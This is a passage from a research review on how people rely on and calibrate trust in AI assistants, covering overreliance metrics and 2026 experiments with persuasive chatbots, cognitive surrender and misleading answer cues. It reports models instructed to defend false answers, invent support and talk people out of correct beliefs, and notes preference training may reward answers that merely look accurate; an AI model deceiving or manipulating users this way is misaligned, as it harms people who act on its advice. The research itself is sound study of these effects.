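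Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers. Here that is 12 questions, because the ideal score is 92 and the AI alone scores 80. The person who chooses when to switch therefore has a reliance loss of one-third and a discrimination loss of one-third.

The right amount of reliance depends on how much information is available. If nothing in the questions or answers indicated who was right, even an ideal decision-maker would follow the AI every time and score 80. Real questions and answers usually give some but not all of this information, so Guo and colleagues have to estimate how much. In their main analysis they assume the ideal decision-maker can learn the answer to every distinct question, so they count some unavoidable errors as failures of discrimination. They report that a more conservative estimate, which groups similar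 questions, supports the same conclusions.

This distinction can change what an experiment seems to show. Bansal and colleagues gave people law school admission test questions and advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the advice didn't improve people's results, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this hurt their results very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy would probably not have helped much, but signs of when it was likely to be wrong might have.

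In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding the human answers to the AI's. We can therefore learn little about participants' judgement from their failure to beat the AI.

The framework also allows for reasonable decisions that turn out badly, because it evaluates a person's strategy rather than the outcome of each decision. Guo and colleagues credit Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) with this distinction.

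Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only a choice between the AI's answer and one's own, so it excludes a forecaster who settles on a figure between the two. A large discrimination loss also doesn't show whether people misjudge the AI's accuracy or their own.

### Which measures researchers use

Researchers have not settled on one measure. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments they reviewed used the older approach of comparing final decisions with the advice, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two measured "technology dominance", or how strongly AI advice influences people's decisions for better or worse. The technology dominance approach uses odds ratios rather than proportions (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024).

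The same behaviour can count as overreliance in one experiment and not in another. If a person and the AI both give the wrong answer and the person keeps her answer, the older approach counts this as overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' ratios leave it out. Overreliance rates from experiments that use different approaches are therefore not directly comparable. Raees and Papangelis also note that researchers pay less attention to underreliance, which eight of the experiments measured, than to overreliance, which 13 measured.

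Twenty of the experiments asked participants to answer before they saw the advice. This lets researchers calculate the two ratios, but it may also change how people behave. Schemmer and colleagues concede that people who have already worked through a question may be more attached to their own answer, which could explain why their participants switched so rarely. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start.

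People often ask an AI assistant a question because they have no answer of their own. They may ask follow-up questions, or keep one paragraph of a reply and rewrite the rest, which makes it hard to tell whether they accepted the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that there may also be no single correct answer to compare with theirs, especially in personal and moral matters. Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for this kind of use.

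### Signs of overreliance in how people work

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in how people use an assistant. They instructed an assistant based on GPT-4 to give false information and defend it if challenged, then asked 77 people to complete three kinds of task using the assistant. Participants summarised a scientific article, planned a trip to Copenhagen, and ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert. They had 15 minutes for each attempt.

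For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance by counting the planted errors left in the participant's final text. For the survival task, they compared the ranking each participant made with the assistant's help to a ranking made without it. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers divided these records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches. They found 154 groups and kept 54 in which levels of overreliance were consistent between two portions of the data. Overreliance was significantly high or low in 18 of these.

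Liu and colleagues identified five patterns:

- When planning the trip, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- People with low overreliance often began the summary or the trip by reading the task carefully before they turned to the assistant.
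- In the survival task, people with high overreliance went back to the assistant for each item, while those with low overreliance read its answer and then did the ranking themselves.
- When writing the summary, people with high overreliance moved large blocks of text, while those with low overreliance corrected particular words and phrases.
- Some people with high overreliance paused during the survival task and questioned the assistant's ranking, but eventually accepted it.

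The last pattern came from only nine people, but it is the most surprising because they had noticed that something might be wrong. One participant reported telling the assistant why they disagreed, "and it convinced me". Suspicion didn't protect these people because they took their doubts to the assistant that had misled them.

The patterns are correlations, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations. A participant may have copied whole paragraphs because time was short, because she didn't care about the task, or because she knew too little to spot the errors. Each pattern also appeared in only one or two of the tasks. The researchers gave every stretch of activity the participant's overreliance score for the whole task, so they can't tell whether she accepted an error during that stretch. They say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

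Because the assistant gave everyone false information, the experiment also can't distinguish overreliance from heavy reliance in general. Someone who pasted whole paragraphs from an accurate assistant would have shown the same pattern and produced a good itinerary. To find out whether people who copy often are worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, researchers would have to give people both kinds and see whether they copied the inaccurate ones less.

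## How well people calibrate their trust in AI assistants

Several experiments in 2026, unlike Liu and colleagues', varied the assistant's accuracy. Participants barely adjusted their reliance on the assistant unless they learned how its advice turned out.

### Five conversations with an advisor

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and planned analyses recorded in advance. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth scaled down to the same size. Participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor in a chat window, for up to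 five minutes each, and answered them again.

The advisor was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. Over the first four conversations, it was always right for some participants, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest. In the fifth, it disagreed with each participant's answer and was right for about half of them. Differences between the groups in the fifth conversation should therefore come from the advisor's earlier record.

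In one experiment, 123 undergraduates learned the correct answer after each conversation, while in another, 128 did not. The table shows the share who adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Advisor's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Always right** | 95% | 90% |
| **Right half the time** | 80% | 88% |
| **Always wrong** | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, there was no measurable difference in how readily students followed an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row and one that had been right four times. They had been told in the instructions that the advisor might be wrong and asked to think critically.

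Even with feedback showing that the advisor was always wrong, 61 per cent of students followed it on the last question, but some would have switched answers anyway. They were unsure about that question, with an average confidence of only 21 per cent in their first answer. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of switching anyway as (1 − confidence) ÷ 2, so a person who is certain never switches and a person with no idea switches half the time. That gives about 40 per cent here. The always-wrong advisor therefore raised switching by roughly 20 percentage points when students had feedback, compared with roughly 50 when they had none.

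Talking to the advisor made students much more confident but no more accurate. In the experiment with feedback, their confidence on the last question rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent.

### Persuading people who already know the answer

Students might have followed the advisor only because they had no firm view of their own. Jones and colleagues tested this with 420 more undergraduates. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 per cent, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly chose who received feedback. They also gave some students a one-line hint from an "AI assistant", without reasons or conversation.

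| | Always right so far | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation, with feedback** | 67% | 21% |
| **Conversation, without feedback** | 38% | 48% |
| **Hint, with feedback** | 25% | 6% |
| **Hint, without feedback** | 19% | 16% |

Again, the advisor's record mattered only to students who had feedback. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance. By the researchers' formula, only about 3 per cent of these students would have switched without advice, so an AI that argued its case could talk many people out of correct answers they felt almost certain about.

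A hint alone did much less to change students' minds than a conversation did. Students evidently wanted reasons first, which is sensible, but the reasons they accepted were bad.

### Whether trust is earned or lost

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and is lost rather than gained. Much of the evidence comes from their last experiment, which used 386 American adults recruited online. Some talked to GPT-5, which was instructed to persuade them, and others to another participant with the same instructions. Everyone who received advice also received feedback.

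Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human advisor's answer 65 per cent of the time, including conversations in which the advisor agreed with them from the start. In the first conversation, before anyone knew how accurate the AI was, it persuaded 83 per cent of the people it disagreed with, while the human advisor persuaded 50 per cent.

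By the last conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90 per cent, not measurably more than at the start, while one that had been right half the time persuaded only 55 per cent. Human advisors with the same records persuaded 51 and 45 per cent respectively, so a good record hardly helped them.

However, the conclusion that trust is lost rather than gained is too strong. True answers are easier to argue for, and the AI defended a true answer in most of the first conversations but only about half of the last ones. Jones and colleagues made a fairer comparison using first conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be right or wrong. In that comparison, a perfect record raised persuasion from 74 to 90 per cent. They had not planned this analysis, and another version of it gave a weaker result.

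The previous experiment also supports this. Students who knew that the advisor had been right four times followed it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for students who had not been told. Feedback about an always-right advisor seems to have raised reliance by about as much as feedback about an always-wrong one lowered it. People trust an AI a good deal at first, but they can come to trust it more if they find out that it was right.

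The comparison with human advisors is also limited, because they were ordinary participants who had to argue against their own first answer on nearly half of the questions. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. The experiment shows that GPT-5 is more persuasive than an untrained stranger, but it may not be more persuasive than a pharmacist.

The difference also doesn't show that people prefer machines. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised it as one, but 53 per cent of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI. People were about as likely to follow an advisor they believed was human as one they believed was an AI, so what the advisors wrote probably mattered more than what people took them to be.

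### Mistakes and deception

After the five conversations, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the advisor's advice in real life. Students who had received feedback about an always-wrong advisor gave it 2.5 out of 7, even though most of them had just followed its advice. Their trust, which Lee and See define as an attitude, had fallen further than their reliance.

These students could not tell why the advisor was wrong. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the possibility that it had made mistakes at 5.7 and the possibility that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers at 5.9. The second explanation was true, since the model could answer the questions correctly without that instruction.

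What a person should do after finding an error depends on whether the assistant was mistaken or lying. She can still trust an honest assistant about train times even if it knows little about drug interactions. If it misled her on purpose, she should worry about every subject on which it might have a reason to do so. But users can learn little about an assistant's honesty from its errors alone, because a false claim reads the same whether it is a mistake or a lie. Five short conversations could not have settled the question, so the students' uncertainty was reasonable.

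### Limits of the experiments

Earlier research found that people can sometimes judge human advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues discuss a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people guessed the dates of historical events. People would see that an adviser who dated the United States Constitution to 1450 was unreliable, but an adviser choosing between two plausible answers can't make such an obvious mistake.

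The design also prevented students from judging the adviser by how often it disagreed with them, as people can in ordinary life. Each student had been confidently right about two of the first four questions and confidently wrong about the other two, so an adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong each disagreed with her twice. If she were instead right about 80 per cent of the things she felt sure of, she could tell the two apart without being told the correct answers. On questions with two possible answers, the adviser that was always right would contradict her 20 per cent of the time, and the one that was always wrong would do so 80 per cent of the time. This method works only on subjects she knows. Across these experiments, 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

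Three of the four experiments used students from the psychology department's participant pool, and nobody earned anything for accuracy. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5. Most importantly, the researchers told the model to persuade people and to lie if necessary. An ordinary assistant makes occasional mistakes and often retracts them when challenged, so the persuasion rates are poor estimates of how often ChatGPT misleads its users. The effect of feedback is more trustworthy, because students with and without feedback faced the same model under the same instructions.

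### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied people who could choose whether to consult an AI assistant. Psychologists commonly distinguish between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave propose adding System 3, reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head.

Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using an AI assistant. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over a limited task but stays in charge of the problem, as when she works out what to multiply and lets a calculator do the multiplication. In cognitive surrender, she adopts the AI's answer as her own with minimal scrutiny. They add that surrender can be rational, since the AI may be better at the task.

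They tested the idea with seven problems that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. In the first study, 121 of the 359 participants worked alone, while the others could consult a version of ChatGPT on the same screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

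People who worked alone got 45.8 per cent of the problems right. Those with access to the assistant got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct, about 25 points better, and 31.5 per cent right when its answer was wrong, about 14 points worse. They opened it for only about half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

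The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the assistant's influence, because the assistant gave the answer that many people would have reached by themselves. People got 54 in every 100 answers wrong without the assistant and about 69 wrong with a misleading one, so the assistant was responsible for roughly 14 of the 69 errors.

People with access to the assistant averaged about 51 per cent overall, against 46 per cent for those without, assuming it was right on half of the problems, as the researchers intended. As in Skitka's flight simulator study, people gained more from good advice than they lost from bad advice, although Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong far more often than Skitka's aid.

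People with the assistant were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those without it. The first study asked for a single rating of the whole test, while the third asked about each problem. In the third study, average confidence was 82 per cent when the assistant was available and 78 per cent when it wasn't, and it was no lower when the assistant was wrong. People were still more often right when they felt more confident.

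These results show that people's accuracy depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. They are weaker evidence for surrender, which concerns what happens in someone's mind. A person who reads a wrong explanation carefully and finds it convincing gives the same answer as one who copies it without reading. Shaw and Nave distinguish automation bias, which concerns particular errors, from surrender, a broader dependence in which deliberation stops, but their experiments mostly measured the errors.

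The paper is a January 2026 preprint, and no other team appears to have repeated the experiments, though Shaw and Nave found the same pattern in their own later studies. Across 1,372 people and 9,593 answers, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times higher when the assistant was right than when it was wrong. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies the idea of surrender to students who learned less from maths problems when they used generative AI. It argues that calculators and search engines caused no such decline because they left the reasoning to the student. The paper interprets its results as surrender but does not test for it, and students who spend less time on their problems would be expected to learn less anyway.

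### Time pressure, money and feedback

In their second study, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds for each problem, expecting this to make them rely more on the assistant. The time limit lowered accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent on problems without the assistant, and from 52 to 39 per cent on problems with it. But people with the time limit opened the assistant slightly less often than people with unlimited time, and they followed about the same share of its wrong answers (72 per cent, compared with 75 per cent).

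If Gilbert's theory is right, people in a hurry should accept more of what they read, because they have less opportunity to reject it. This is a loose test of the theory, because a countdown differs from an interruption just after reading, and some participants may have run out of time before they could enter the assistant's answer.

People under time pressure could still benefit from consulting the assistant. When it was correct, those who used it at least twice got 71 per cent right, while those who used it once or never averaged 34 per cent. When it was wrong, the more frequent users got only 12 per cent right.

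In the third study, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92 per cent compared with 88. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

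Because the assistant's errors came at random, people could learn from feedback that it was unreliable but not which problems it would get wrong. They probably got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones because they worked through more of the problems themselves. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so their effects cannot be separated.

People who had the money and feedback also did much better without the assistant, getting 64 per cent right compared with 42 per cent in the control group. When the assistant was wrong, they got 46 per cent right and the control group got 31 per cent. Compared with working alone, wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the motivated group and about 12 in the control group. These estimates are rough because each person answered only one problem without the assistant, but they don't suggest that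 motivation reduced the harm from bad advice, even though it made people reject more of it.

In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, and those who scored higher on an intelligence test followed fewer. Intelligence scores did not predict this in their second study. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than the rest.

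### Saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored answers as right or wrong, but a person who is unsure may do better not to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI changes how often people decline to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. They chose details seldom described online, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

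In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In another experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and no money was at stake, they were 35 and 1 per cent.

Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. Under this rule, people gain on average by answering only when they are more than 50 per cent likely to be right. The results below are from the experiment that reminded people of the rule before every question. The wrong answers and average results can be calculated from the published figures.

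| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average result per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 27% | 32% | 41% | −0.5 cents |
| **With AI** | 16% | 76% | 8% | −6 cents |

Over six questions, people without AI lost about 3 cents on average and those with it lost about 36 cents. The payments helped a little. Without them, people with AI declined only 2 per cent of questions, got 11 per cent right, and consulted the AI more often. The researchers had predicted that payments would increase declining less among people with AI, but the increase was similar with and without AI.

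People consulted the AI on about five of the six film questions, far more often than Shaw and Nave's participants did on reasoning problems. That makes sense, because people can't work out a film detail, such as the colour of a turtle, the way they can work out the price of a ball.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who expects an AI to be right about most films has a reason to answer rather than decline once she has consulted it. Newer models the researchers tried did get many of these questions right, though all failed on the hardest one. The experiments show that people didn't detect an unreliable source, but they don't settle whether people should have detected it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people stop declining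 to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

### Confidence in one's own answers

A person deciding whether to overrule an AI has to judge both the AI's answer and her own. She can do this well only if her self-confidence matches her accuracy, so she has to calibrate it as well as her trust in the AI.

In one of the film experiments, people without AI and with no money at stake reported average confidence of about 30 per cent and got 28 per cent of the questions right, so their average confidence was close to their accuracy. People with AI reported confidence of 76 per cent but got 10 per cent right. When money was at stake, people with AI still reported confidence above 73 per cent but got only 17 per cent right.

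AI help can make people either overconfident or underconfident. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, had people make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support. Confidence matched accuracy best among those who worked unaided. People who had help with judgement became overconfident, but those who had help with both memory and judgement became underconfident.

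This is a short conference paper about one kind of task. The difference may have arisen because people who had handed over nearly everything felt that little of the result was theirs. If so, either kind of help could lead to misplaced reliance. An overconfident person sees no need to check the joint answer, while an underconfident one may defer too readily the next time the AI contradicts her.

### Whether people check an organisation's chatbot

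In these experiments, no person or organisation vouched for the AI's answers. Many people now encounter AI as the official assistant of an airline, a hospital or an employer, and they may assume that the organisation has checked what it tells them. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

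*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether people verify what organizations' chatbots tell them. It distinguishes three things that researchers often treat as one: being sceptical of an answer, checking it against another source, and acting on it. People may suspect an answer but be too busy to check it, or check it and miss the error. They may also reject a wrong answer without checking it.

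Blanchard and colleagues classify 18 studies, all of which examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism. Studies of organisations' own chatbots in real use are rare, and most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as using an AI search tool to choose a car. Blanchard and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody yet knows whether people check an organisation's chatbot less than they would an ordinary web search or another source. An organisation's name could make people less careful, but that is still a guess.

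The review also describes a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, no better than people using their usual sources. Believing everything they read can't fully explain people's poor results. They may have left out symptoms the model needed or passed over a correct suggestion, but the overall scores don't show which.

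### What the results imply about vigilance

Mercier argues that people are good at rejecting harmful messages, and some of these results support him. In Jones and colleagues' study, students who received no feedback discussed answers they felt sure about with an AI. It persuaded them 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. Students who received only a hint showed no such difference, so those who had the discussion seem to have been responding to the quality of the arguments.

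This vigilance depended on what people already believed. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a true claim had an advantage over a false one of only about 1 percentage point when people were 50 per cent confident in their first answer, but about 17 points when they were 90 per cent confident. People mostly ask an assistant about things they are unsure of, where true claims had almost no advantage.

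The same estimates suggest that people are less stubborn than Mercier's account might imply. Among those who were 90 per cent confident, an AI persuaded about 77 per cent of those who were wrong and about 60 per cent of those who were right. So the woman who is sure her painkiller is safe would probably accept a correct warning from an assistant that argued its case, but an assistant arguing for something false would also have a good chance of persuading her.

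It is harder for Mercier to explain why students did not judge the advisor by what they had noticed. Students without feedback often rejected its false claims during the first four conversations, but in the fifth they followed it as readily as other students followed an advisor that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. In the experiment on questions they were unsure about, students rated an always-wrong advisor as wrong more often than an always-right one, but relied on it no less.

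Sperber and colleagues' evidence that three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate comes from experiments in which the errors were easy to see. Jones's students behaved similarly once feedback made the advisor's errors equally obvious. Without feedback, they behaved more as Levine's truth default predicts, and presumed the advisor was reliable until they got evidence from elsewhere. The most reasonable conclusion is that people check a claim against what they know and revise their opinion of its source when they learn whether it was right, but judge the source poorly when they can do neither.

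Outside the laboratory, people often can't find out whether an assistant's advice was good. Someone who takes its advice about a pension may wait decades for the result, and someone who follows its advice on a job application and is turned down can't tell whether the advice was to blame. Feedback can also mislead. Some common painkillers raise blood pressure without symptoms. If an assistant wrongly tells a woman with a sore knee that one of these is safe for her, her knee will stop hurting, she will feel well, and she will probably trust the assistant more the next time.

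## Features of AI answers that mislead trust

People who never learn whether an assistant's advice was right have to judge each answer by its appearance. They may notice how well it is written, how sure it sounds, how much detail it gives and whether it agrees with them. These cues are fairly useful for judging people but less so for language models.

### Why familiar cues fail

A cue is useful only if right answers have it more often than wrong ones. Suppose a woman's acquaintances are right about medicines 60 per cent of the time. Their answers are confident and detailed 80 per cent of the time when right, but only 30 per cent of the time when wrong. Out of 100 answers, 48 are confident and right (60 × 0.80) and 12 are confident and wrong (40 × 0.30). A confident answer therefore has an 80 per cent chance of being right, while the other answers have only a 30 per cent chance.

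Now suppose an AI assistant is also right 60 per cent of the time, but sounds assured in 95 per cent of both its right and its wrong answers. Its assured answers are still right only 60 per cent of the time. If the woman judges the assistant as she judges her acquaintances, she will overestimate the accuracy of its assured answers by 20 percentage points.

Detail and assurance suggest that a person knows the subject because they are hard to fake. Someone who doesn't know how a drug works has to invent a mechanism, keep the story consistent and risk embarrassment if a listener knows better. Swindlers make that effort, but most people who don't know an answer hesitate or say little. A language model can produce a wrong explanation as easily as a right one. Blanchard and colleagues note that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent.

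Training may contribute to misplaced trust. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that models explain their answers by default because developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer longer replies. If the people rating the answers can't tell which ones are accurate, this training rewards answers for looking accurate.

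The cues still seem to have some connection with accuracy. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) perceived an AI's genuine answers as more confident than its hallucinations. The question is how much information the cues carry, and whether people give them too much weight.

### Tone and length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the probability the model assigned to those answers, which users normally don't see. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

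The researchers measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The three models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the models' explanations did not convey.

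On multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly due to the choice of questions, since the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. The two models used answered only 55 and 50 per cent correctly, and a participant used to asking easier questions could reasonably have expected better. The models in the study were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old, so little can be inferred about current systems from their error rates.

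In a further experiment, some explanations began by saying that the model was sure of the answer, others that it was somewhat sure or not sure. Participants' confidence rose with each level of stated certainty. They were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and a statement of certainty. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

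People can still use tone well when it is informative. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' calibration and discrimination both improved. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is probably wrong doesn't tell someone the right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants overruled the model mostly on questions where it was weak. The model was right on only 39 per cent of those questions, but the participants' replacement answers were right on only 33 per cent.

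A more confident answer isn't always more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI's response, and rate them again. The responses varied in how much detail they gave (facts, statistics and citations) and in how confident they sounded, from "might" to "without a doubt". Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident answers also moved people's ratings but were less likely to make them change sides.

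The two experiments may have produced different results because they measured different things. Steyvers and colleagues asked whether the AI was right, while Wu and colleagues asked people to revise a position they had just taken. People may find it easier to give way to someone who admits some doubt. But when the AI sounded unsure, people were also more likely to move away from its view, often because they had misread which side it was on.

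The evidence on length is mixed too. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm an assistant's answers were and how closely they were tailored to the user. Neither the length nor the readability of the answers predicted how much people's confidence changed. But both varied along with warmth and tailoring, so the analysis can't isolate their effects. Extra words probably matter mainly when they appear to add reasons, as they did in Steyvers and colleagues' longer explanations.

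### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. Each answer had an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave details that supported the answer but did not necessarily describe how a model arrived at it.

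The last row of the table averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with right answers** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| **Agreed with wrong answers** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| **Participants' own accuracy** | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The comparisons between columns are more useful. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

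If Theta had been right 90 per cent of the time and participants had agreed with it at the same rates, they would have been right 63 per cent of the time with the answer alone and 72 per cent with an explanation, but they would still have accepted most of its errors.

Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Kim's results are consistent with this. When a right answer came without sources, 71 per cent of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it had no explanation, compared with 28 per cent if it had one. When the answer was wrong, the figures were almost the same.

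But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37 per cent of the questions right, and those who had sources but didn't open them got 24 per cent. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the difference may overstate the effect of clicking. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted Theta's errors. Links to pages that don't support the claim would still reassure people who never open them, and checking them would waste time.

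Sources can also raise confidence in the wrong conclusion. Kim's participants were more confident after seeing sources, even when Theta was wrong and they agreed with it less often. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people who had extra evidence were too confident in their wrong judgements. They were more confident with retrieved passages than with an AI's explanation.

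People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Although such errors were visible on the page, people still agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions occurred naturally and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions may account for the difference.

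### Displayed reasoning and human-like manner

Many models now generate a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. This can make the answer more accurate. An interface may display the steps, a summary of them, or only a label such as "analysing". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that users mistake this display for a record of how the system reached its answer. The paper cites research showing that the steps don't always reflect the process that produced the answer.

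Lack and colleagues explain in two parts how this might mislead people. First, steps such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" resemble human thought, so they make the system seem like something that could be asked to judge or decide. Second, a user defers to the system only if she also believes that it knows more than she does. As they point out, people think too, but most of us wouldn't ask just anyone to calculate a drug dosage.

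This is a conceptual argument, and Lack and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference. Kim's experiment is the closest test, but it used short explanations of answers rather than displayed reasoning. A longer display might persuade people more because it looks like effort. It might also give them more chances to notice a contradiction, in which case hiding the steps would remove a useful cue.

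A human-like manner may also mislead people. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of theories and earlier findings, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind language that resembles human speech. Pareidolia is the tendency to see faces in clouds and other random patterns. Descartes thought that using words appropriately in endlessly varied situations was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Until recently only people could do this, so fluent conversation was good evidence of a human mind. Freire and colleagues argue that people may keep responding to a program as if it had a human mind, even when they know what it is.

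They trace the tendency back to ELIZA, an early chatbot whose superficial cues led users to credit it with understanding. But seeing a mind in a program is different from trusting its advice, and one experiment counts against a simple link between the two. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made an AI write short messages at human speed. People rated this version as more human-like than the unrestricted one, but it persuaded them less. The restricted version also gave less information, so a human-like manner may still have had some effect of its own, though evidently less than the information did.

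### Whether users can learn new cues

One reply to the argument about cues is that users will adapt. People who learn that fluent prose is weak evidence of accuracy could start looking for other signs, and Kim's participants seem to have done so without any training. Nineteen said they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself, and 29 said they had disagreed when it gave no sources.

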